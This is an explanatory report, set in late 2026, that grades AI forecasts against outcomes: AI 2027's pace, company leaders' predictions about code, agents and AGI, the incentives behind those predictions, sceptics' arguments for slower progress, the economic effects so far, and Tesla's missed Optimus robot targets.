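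Ajeya Cotra came third among the survey's 421 forecasters. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and that her revenue forecast was far too low. For the end of 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent time horizon, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, already near that upper figure, so within a year she went from overestimating AI's measured abilities to underestimating them.

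### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives many specific numbers, partly so that people can check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast each quantity was moving with the scenario, and concluded in February that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's runaway year, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 percent of the pace, the runaway would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029.

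Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. The published graph of time horizons contained a mistake, so progress was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether one compares it with the graph or the model behind it. The average also depends on the method used. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first; averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84 percent.

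A preliminary update in July raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent of the scenario's, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent. A comment at Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, reports that valuation had caught up with the predicted trend and that revenue had moved further ahead of it. By September the scenario's largest AI company had annualised revenue of $38 billion, while Anthropic, according to Todd, had around $65 billion. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. That comparison covers only the research speedup, and progress could still be behind the scenario's other predictions.

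The *AI 2027* forecasters' own AGI dates moved more than these grades did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median at around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 from late 2022. It was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Several newspapers exaggerated this last delay by comparing the old *most likely* year with the new *median*. Revisions since then have moved the date earlier. A forecaster who revises in both directions is at least responding to evidence, but any single date deserves little confidence when it can shift by two or three years within a year.

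Kokotajlo has a longer record too. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote an essay predicting each year up to 2026. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews those predictions with him. He correctly predicted the excitement about AI and its revenue in 2023, training runs costing over $100 million, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He also predicted America's restrictions on selling chips to China, but dated them two years too late. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and political groups retreating to separate versions of the internet, which mostly didn't happen, and he expected new chip factories to open faster than they did. He was much better at predicting what the technology would do than what governments, voters and builders would do. If that is typical, forecasts of AI's capabilities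 deserve more trust than forecasts of its effects on society.

### Leaders' forecasts, in their own words

In March 2025 Amodei said of AI writing 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify the design. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

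*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judges the forecast generously by counting only Anthropic's code. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The company's total would be closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it included all useful code, even scripts that someone runs once and discards, but few people who heard the forecast would have had that measure in mind.

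That autumn, Amodei told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more worried by this reluctance to admit that the prediction was wrong than by the error itself.

AI then caught up with the forecast, at least for some engineers. Redwood had expected the 90 percent mark to take nine to 15 months, rather than three to six. Ten months after the forecast, Nolan (2026) published *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. One of those engineers, Anthropic's Boris Cherny, predicted in Fortune (2026) that "most of the industry" would see similar figures within months. These are individuals' accounts of their own work, not company averages. Still, a delay of two or three times the original wait would fit Todd's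 rule. Even if AI did write 90 percent of the code, the gain in productivity would be smaller than that figure suggests, because AI can easily produce a lot of low-value code. Redwood guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done.

In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to get wrong. Without it, the forecast was about half right. Agents did join the workforce in programming, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025. But general-purpose assistants struggled to find users that year, and Todd's figure of 5.7 percent of work tasks is little evidence that agents had transformed the output of most companies.

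Elon Musk said in 2024, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judges this mostly false but hard to grade because AI's abilities are uneven. Musk's claim is defensible for breadth of knowledge. By the end of 2025 the best model scored 37 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions come from so many specialties that probably no one person could match it. But AI wasn't smarter than every human in any ordinary sense, because it still failed most of a list of demanding tasks set out by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He had predicted that no system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025, and the same review finds him right.

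Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said in July 2025 that "world-class mathematicians" based on AI were likely within a year. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt proved nearly right. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem 14 months after his forecast, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other open problems. As a forecast of what AI could prove, Schmidt's was far better than the researchers' median of 2054. It was arguably still two months off, and a world-class mathematician arguably must also decide which problems are worth solving, which Hassabis thinks AI can't yet do.

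| Forecast | On a lenient reading | On a strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code by September 2025 | True of some teams at Anthropic | False of Anthropic as a whole, and of the industry |
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | True of coding agents | No material change in most companies' output |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | True of breadth of knowledge | False, since models failed at many things people can do |
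| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians by July 2026 | True, give or take two months | Not yet, if they must also pose the problems |

Leaders have also been too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Hassabis also expected a result like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take longer. Lists of failed predictions rarely include these errors, because people don't feel misled by them.

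### How the choice of forecasts makes the score

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives AI forecasters a success rate of 20 percent. The site collects the "loudest" public predictions, and by September it had settled five of its 11. The four misses are Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's about agents, Musk's about intelligence, and a 2016 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about replacing radiologists. The only success is a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

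With only five entries, each verdict changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. The rate would be three in seven, or 43 percent, if the site had also included Schmidt's forecast, read leniently, and one by Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher. Schrittwieser predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. A stricter grader who required 80 percent reliability would count his forecast as a miss.

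The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a useful history of overconfidence. For example, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. But the archive can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail, because it lists only those that have failed or are still open.

*2025 in AI predictions* covers far more forecasts and finds that most of those about 2025 expected too much. It explains this partly by noting that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. Todd reaches the opposite conclusion largely because he looks at panels. Panel organisers ask everyone the same question and record the dull answers along with the bold ones, so panels give a better picture of what informed people believed. The weakness of panels is that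 organisers prefer questions with clear numerical answers, and AI has improved fastest in the areas where such answers exist.

AGI forecasts are also hard to judge by their record, because until AGI arrives, the only ones that can be proved wrong are those that predicted it too early. A forecast of "not before 2050", for example, can fail only if AGI arrives before then. The long list of failed dates is therefore what we would expect whether AGI is two years away or fifty. It does show that forecasters' confidence and eminence have been poor guides to their accuracy.

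### What leaders stand to gain

The leaders' most obvious incentive to predict that AGI is near is financial. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025 was about 25 times its annualised revenue at the end of that year. Investors pay such a price only if they expect far larger profits later, and those profits are easier to imagine if they believe AGI is near. A company selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in 2026, has the same reason to sound optimistic.

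But leaders have more reason to be accurate in a share-sale filing, where a false statement can bring lawsuits, than on a podcast, where exaggeration usually has no consequences. Redwood Research similarly trusts the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models much more than Amodei's unscripted remarks. On that basis, the warning in Anthropic's filing about accelerating research is more credible than the claim about 90 percent of code.

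Even an official document can state a forecast carelessly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 letter to the White House, which forecasts powerful AI by early 2027. The letter cites Amodei's essay for this forecast but changes his "could" to "we expect". Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

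Short timelines also help companies recruit and keep staff. Someone who could work anywhere is more likely to join a laboratory that seems about to build the most important technology in history, and less likely to leave just before it does.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also once gave it a reason to declare AGI early. The contract licensed only pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. A declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models, which gave Microsoft a reason to object. In December 2024, the press reported that the two companies had privately linked AGI to $100 billion in profits, a measure of business success rather than intelligence. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration.

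That clause gave OpenAI a motive to stretch the definition of AGI or to choose when to declare that it had been reached, but a weaker motive to name any particular year. At most, seeming close to AGI might have improved its bargaining position when the two companies renegotiated. The clause can't explain why Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", because it no longer applied by then.

### Who supplies the evidence, and what forecasts do

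The companies' interests affect the evidence as well as the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems didn't learn that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to it until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Outside testers often get lower scores than developers report. Much of what outsiders hear about AI speeding up AI research comes from company staff, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

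Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Such independence is hard to achieve. The researchers disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of their own review, under their direction.

Forecasts can also influence what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The industry adopted the trend as its timetable, and companies invested to keep up with it for fear of falling behind. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2028 may likewise attract the money, chips and researchers that make that date more likely, while a pessimistic forecast may discourage investment and delay AGI. A correct forecast would then partly reflect the leader's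 influence. That influence has limits, since investor enthusiasm could not have produced the machine Minsky forecast for 1978.

### Replies to the charge of bias

Leaders can answer that they see models months before anyone else does. This is an advantage, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when it included models the public had never used. But early access helps most with forecasts for the next year, and much less with judging whether an unsolved problem will delay progress in 2029. Even with it, OpenAI predicted only "very small discoveries" for 2026.

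Some forecasts also invite regulation. Amodei says that powerful AI is a danger to the world and may be only a year or two away. A company that cared only about its share price would probably play down the danger. But asking for regulation isn't always against a company's interests. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large, established companies over start-ups, because the large ones can afford to comply.

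Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun runs a company built on an alternative to language models, and Marcus is well known largely as a critic of the field. Marcus was right about the list of tasks and wrong about Schmidt, and knowing his motives would not have helped anyone predict either outcome.

The leaders may also have short timelines because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a company trying to build it. In 2011, long before DeepMind had a valuable product to sell, Shane Legg gave 2028 as his median. Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI, which could reflect his employer's influence, but it stayed there after he left in 2024 and became a critic of the industry. Neither case proves much on its own, but both are hard to explain by financial interest.

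### Testing for bias

A wrong forecast doesn't by itself show that a leader is biased, because an honest mistake can produce the same date. It would help to know whether the leader makes bigger claims in public than in private, whether the errors all point the same way, and what the leader does after a forecast proves wrong.

Evidence on private beliefs is scarce, but what exists suggests that people at Anthropic believe the company's public forecasts. Its public and confidential estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research were consistent, and nearly all the staff it surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Many of those staff own shares, so they aren't neutral.

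The leaders' errors differ in direction. Musk's wrong predictions about when AI will surpass people have all been too early, and he has replaced each missed date with another about a year away. That pattern justifies discounting his dates heavily, whatever its cause. Hassabis has been both too early and too late. Amodei was too early about code, but only by a few months, and AI researchers with no company to promote made a far larger error about mathematics. If their error was honest, it would be odd to treat Amodei's smaller one as proof of bad faith.

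Amodei's later claim that the forecast had come true is better evidence of bias than the forecast itself. He had the company's figures, or could have asked for them, and his mistake made both him and Anthropic look better. His larger forecast will soon provide a similar test. Anthropic's letter to the White House gives a date of early 2027, and his January 2026 essay allows until early 2028. Without the checkable intermediate predictions that Redwood Research asked for, outsiders will have to wait until the deadline to learn whether he was right and, if he wasn't, whether he admits it.

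## Why do some researchers expect AGI later, or its effects to come slowly?

Some people who doubt the company leaders' timelines think present methods won't produce AGI soon. Others think even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy, so the date of AGI matters less than the leaders suppose. Some hold both views. Results in 2026 weakened several arguments for later AGI, but models still don't retain what they learn from experience and are still unreliable on long, poorly defined tasks. The economic data so far are consistent with slow effects, but they would look much the same at the start of a rapid change.

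### Models that stop learning

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away (Fortune, 2025). A second Fortune story (2025) quotes his main complaint, which was that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer, and couldn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years. Willison (2025) points out that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, a much higher standard than a program that uses tools.

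Memory matters for this standard because much of an employee's value comes from learning on the job. An intern should learn from a manager's corrections and, after a year, know things about the firm that nobody wrote down, but today's models can only reread saved notes.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the strongest version of this argument. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects that a language model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, "never change" once the model is in use. He thinks the world is far too complex for any training data to cover, so a system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. AI companies try to make up for the shortage of data by generating more with software, which he calls "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, adds that human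 experts still have to decide which generated data are any good.

Training the model further on each new experience doesn't solve this, because adjusting the weights to fit one new example also damages what they had stored before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids the worst of this damage by collecting data from many users and updating its model in one large batch. That works for lessons that thousands of users share, but not for teaching one firm's habits to its own copy of the model.

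Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". In his design, each weight has its own learned step size, which sets how much the weight changes in response to an error. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that matter to it. The network also needs new random units, because ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually loses that variety. Sutton's method, continual backprop, keeps adding these units, and training determines which are useful. Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing model, so they would have to train a new one from scratch.

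Models did get much better at learning within a single task in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can't cope with anything unfamiliar, even if OpenAI's harness helped. The year's mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against Sutton's view. He points out that in mathematics and games the system already knows what each move will do, while in most of life it would have to learn this first. LeCun makes a similar argument about world models. None of these results shows a model building up a skill over months of work, so the argument about that kind of learning still stands.

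But this argument is about methods and doesn't imply a late date. Sutton says the kind of mind he wants is "within reach", and he hopes to have much better continual learning in the next couple of years. He has a company to promote, but if he is right, continual learning could arrive in time for the leaders' dates. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn limits their usefulness at work. Patel (2026) repeats the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

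### Uneven abilities

Gary Marcus is the best-known critic of the claim that AGI is near. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he later wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that people who say AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The paper applies this argument even to correct solutions of open problems in mathematics.

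They are right that a system's strong performance on some tasks doesn't show how well it does on its weakest ones, and under a definition like Legg's, its worst failures decide whether it counts as AGI. METR's November tests also support them, since its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. However, models are improving where they are weakest, and Marcus has acknowledged progress. According to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*, in April 2026 he called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM".

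Unevenness also does more harm than an average score suggests. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes a paper by the economist Joshua Gans that explains this with the "inspection paradox". Suppose a model's knowledge of contract law has two gaps, with widths of 1 and 9. The average width is 5. But a question that falls into a gap is nine times as likely to fall into the wider one, so the average width of the gap it falls into is 8.2. Users therefore run into the model's widest gaps more often than its developer would expect from a list of them. After seeing 19 good contract reviews, a lawyer may trust a twentieth that is confidently wrong about a routine clause. According to Econlib, larger models don't fix this unpredictability, and firms will have to keep paying people to check the output.

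In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why the gaps should last. He or she suggests that a company could pay people to let it record them doing any task that AI does badly, then add the recordings to the next training run. Javed's objection that this depends on human experts is weak for existing jobs, such as accounting, because plenty of people who do them are available to record. The objection is stronger for work that nobody yet knows how to do, which Hassabis's definition of AGI requires.

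### The march of nines

Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, expects AI reliability to improve slowly, as it did there. *Andrej Karpathy*, a forum thread about his interview, quotes him calling this a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine. Each additional nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes about the same amount of work. He said his team achieved two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

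METR's curve has the same property. With the slope implied by GPT-5's results, each doubling of a model's time horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by about 1.76. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent requires multiplying the odds by 11, which takes about four doublings, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about four more. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, each additional nine of reliability takes about 15 months.

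| Success rate on a task that AI now completes half the time | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3.9 | 14 months |
| 99 percent | 8.1 | 29 months |
| 99.9 percent | 12.2 | 44 months |

On these figures, if an AI completes half of all week-long software tasks in September 2026, a successor would complete 99 percent of them in early 2029. The calculation assumes that the slope stays the same and the curve holds at success rates METR hasn't measured. It also covers only tasks that a program can score, and reliability on ill-defined work may be improving far more slowly. Karpathy's argument therefore supports a delay of some years between an impressive agent and a dependable one, but for software it doesn't by itself support a delay of a decade.

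Parts of Karpathy's case are now out of date. Agents can operate a computer, though not yet reliably, and OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern that works under supervision. His estimate of a decade looks too long for well-specified programming and research, but it is still a reasonable guess for an AI that could do an intern's job in an ordinary office, where it would get vague instructions and have to remember them.

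### When computing power stops growing so fast

AI has improved partly because companies have kept spending more on computing power, but they can't increase that spending indefinitely. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. If that cost tripled every year, equivalent models in 2030 would cost $810 billion. Marcus doubts that AI will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in.

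Slower growth in computing power would delay progress without stopping it. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms made it three times as effective each year, effective compute would grow nearly 11-fold a year. If growth in training compute fell to 1.5-fold, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same gain would take about 60 percent longer. The delay would be greater if algorithms also improved more slowly because researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

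So far, people who announced a slowdown have been wrong. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. In February, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the growth in time horizons was an S-curve about to flatten. The same day, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Todd predicted in March 2025 that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and better agent software would all keep working through 2028. He finds that so far they have.

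The argument that rising costs will slow AI progress still holds for the end of the decade. It barely weakens the forecasts of Amodei and Hassabis, who expect AGI before the costs become unaffordable. It matters much more if they are wrong, because progress would then slow just as the remaining problems turned out to be harder than they had thought.

### From method to reorganised work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a different argument, which doesn't depend on AI progress slowing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have large effects. In his July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

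*AI as Normal Technology* divides AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

| Stage | Example | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Computation is expensive, and some data come only from acting in the real world |
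| Products | An AI code editor | Developers must make an unpredictable model dependable for a particular trade |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People must learn what the tool is good for and change their habits |
| Adaptation | "Extreme personalization" | Organisations, laws and norms must change, often together |

Even if a model could assess insurance claims as well as an experienced adjuster, an insurer would need time to put it to use. Somebody would first have to connect it to the insurer's records and build a product that flags doubtful cases. The adjusters would then have to learn which claims to trust it with. Finally, the insurer would have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, redesign the adjusters' jobs and satisfy the regulator. A more capable model might shorten the technical work, but it wouldn't make the regulator act faster. Narayanan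 and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a tool, from diffusion, which depends on what people do with it and for how long. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which seems to contradict the expectation of slow effects, but they reply that this figure counted curious early users and that reaching 200 million apparently took another year. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

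That example also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though. By their own account, use of reasoning models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching users to one automatically. A single product change removed a barrier that had looked like a stubborn habit, although legal and organisational barriers are unlikely to be removed so easily.

### Why they deny that AGI is a milestone

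In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had clearly worked and changed world politics at once. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, because no particular level of ability has special significance and the economic effects would come only in the later stages. Brockman's "AGI era" briefing in September 2026 was a fair test of whether the arrival would be obvious, and reporters couldn't agree on what he had claimed.

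They also think OpenAI's charter definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. If society refuses, AI can't do the whole job, however capable it is, and no laboratory test would reveal this. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

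This goes too far, because an insurer would have good reason to change its plans if it learned that a system could do nearly all its office work cheaply, even if adopting the system took fifteen years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against the idea that adoption would be sudden.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one exception, which is AI that improves itself. They admit in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong in that case, and in his 2026 lecture Narayanan argued that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. Four months later, METR found that AI had helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic. This makes the exception more plausible, though people still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that even a self-improving AI can't redesign the courts or the health service.

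### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike earlier inventions, AI might help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but an AI system might write the software that connects it to an insurer's old records, train the adjusters and answer their questions at any hour. theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, it can also do the work of adoption. New firms might not need to reorganise, since they could start with AI doing most of the work and take customers from older firms that were slow to change.

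Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI development to be slow because each advance depends on people first using the last one widely and learning from it. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of their essay, describes a possible counterargument, that an AI that becomes superhuman at programming may have acquired general skills, such as planning, that let it advance quickly in other fields with little feedback from use.

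They reply that the worst bottlenecks lie outside the AI. They find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. In legal services, for instance, competition can lead lawyers on both sides to use the gain to produce more work, leaving society no better off.

Both accounts are probably right about different industries. A software firm can change its tools in a week and sell the result worldwide. Regulation prevents a hospital from moving that fast, and a new firm can't easily compete with it by ignoring the rules. If so, rapid change would come first in lightly regulated work that people do entirely on computers, which is a large part of the economy but far from all of it.

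### What has happened to firms, profits and jobs

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November, found that in the third quarter 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Narayanan and Kapoor mean this kind of gap when they distinguish access from diffusion. Vinsel thinks people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

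In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey. This figure includes effects of any size, so a company that saved a little in 2025 and a great deal in 2026 would count the same both times.

Effects on employment are also small. HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Fortune reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than a million US layoffs of all kinds in an ordinary month. The count misses jobs that firms never advertised, and it includes any layoffs for which AI was only an excuse. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to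 data centres are 319,000 above trend, so for now AI may have created more jobs than those layoffs removed.

Revenue is the exception. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026, when it reached $100 billion by Todd's count. Customers don't increase their spending that fast on something they find useless, though they may be paying for experiments they later abandon. Marcus points out that revenue isn't profit, and that competition has pushed prices down while training costs have risen.

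### Slow spread or the start of something fast

A quantity that doubles or triples every year is hard to see in national statistics until shortly before it dominates them. The two companies' combined revenue, at $100 billion a year in 2026, would equal about a third of 1 percent of annual US output. If it grew by another $100 billion each year, it would reach $500 billion in 2030, still under 2 percent of today's output. If it tripled each year, it would reach $8.1 trillion, more than a quarter of today's output. Both paths are consistent with conditions in July 2026, when unemployment is low and finance directors are unimpressed. The modest effects so far therefore can't refute the leaders' forecasts, but rapid revenue growth doesn't prove that the rest of the economy will follow.

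The most useful measure to watch is labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. An essay that Belshaw quotes in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* predicts that a rapid transformation would raise capital's share dramatically and lower labour's. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI hasn't yet taken over, as they did after earlier inventions, which should keep labour's share from falling quickly. If it fell by several percentage points within two or three years, across many industries and while total output was growing strongly, the view that AI will spread slowly would be very hard to defend. The growth in output matters because a recession can also cost people their jobs.

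## What have company leaders promised about humanoid robots, and what has been delivered?

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, but most went to entertainers, researchers and centres that collect training data. Tesla has missed most of the dates Elon Musk gave for its Optimus robot. A few other makers have robots doing narrow jobs for paying customers, but nobody publishes a count of the robots that work without supervision.

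### Optimus

When Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, a dancer in a bodysuit played the robot. He promised a prototype for the following year, and one walked on stage in September 2022. He then said Optimus would probably cost less than $20,000 and reach buyers within three to five years.

Musk's next forecasts were about Tesla's own factories. According to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026), in June 2024 he expected one or two thousand Optimus robots to be working there by 2025. In January 2025 he said Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 that year, and he was "confident" that several thousand would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he told investors that Optimus had done some basic tasks but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way".

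This missed forecast was worse than a wrong AGI date would be, because Musk was predicting his own company's output less than a year ahead and could have consulted its engineers.

Outsiders don't know exactly how many robots Tesla built in 2025. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), another firm, Counterpoint Research, estimated that Tesla accounted for nearly 5 percent of the year's installations, which would be about 800 robots. Both figures are less than a tenth of the target.

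Outside customers have also had to wait longer. Musk had hoped for "high production" in 2026 so that other companies could use the robots, but in January 2026 he warned that early output would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). Tesla nevertheless had a target of 50,000 to 100,000 robots for the year, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production*.

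| When | Promise | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Kept |
| 2022 | Ready for production by 2023 | Missed by about three years |
| September 2022 | A price under $20,000, with deliveries between 2025 and 2027 | Open; Tesla has not put the robot on sale |
| June 2024 | One or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, several thousand of them useful | Missed; probably under 1,000 built, and none in material use |
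| January 2026 | A third-generation robot on show by the end of March | Missed |
| January 2026, at Davos | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Open |
| April 2026 | Production at Fremont, California, from late July or August | Kept |
| 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 robots that year | Almost certainly missed |

### What Fremont is making

Tesla stopped building two of its car models in May 2026 to make room for Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in spring to several hundred in August. Managers hoped to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even at 1,000 a week from the start of August, Tesla would build about 22,000 more robots by the end of December, less than half of its lower target.

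Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data. The few in its factories do pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas. The version Tesla plans to sell must first pass stricter durability tests.

Musk has a reasonable explanation for building robots before they are useful. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla gathers driving data from customers' cars but has no such fleet of Optimus robots, so it has to make many of them and let them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Tesla's production figures are therefore poor evidence of what the robots can do.

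On the October earnings call, Musk said he expected the remaining design and AI problems to last until about the end of 2027, when deliveries to other companies might begin. He also thought the line would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate of a million robots a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). In December he predicted large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). He did not say how many robots that meant, and Tesla's quarterly report has a dash in place of a capacity figure for Optimus (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

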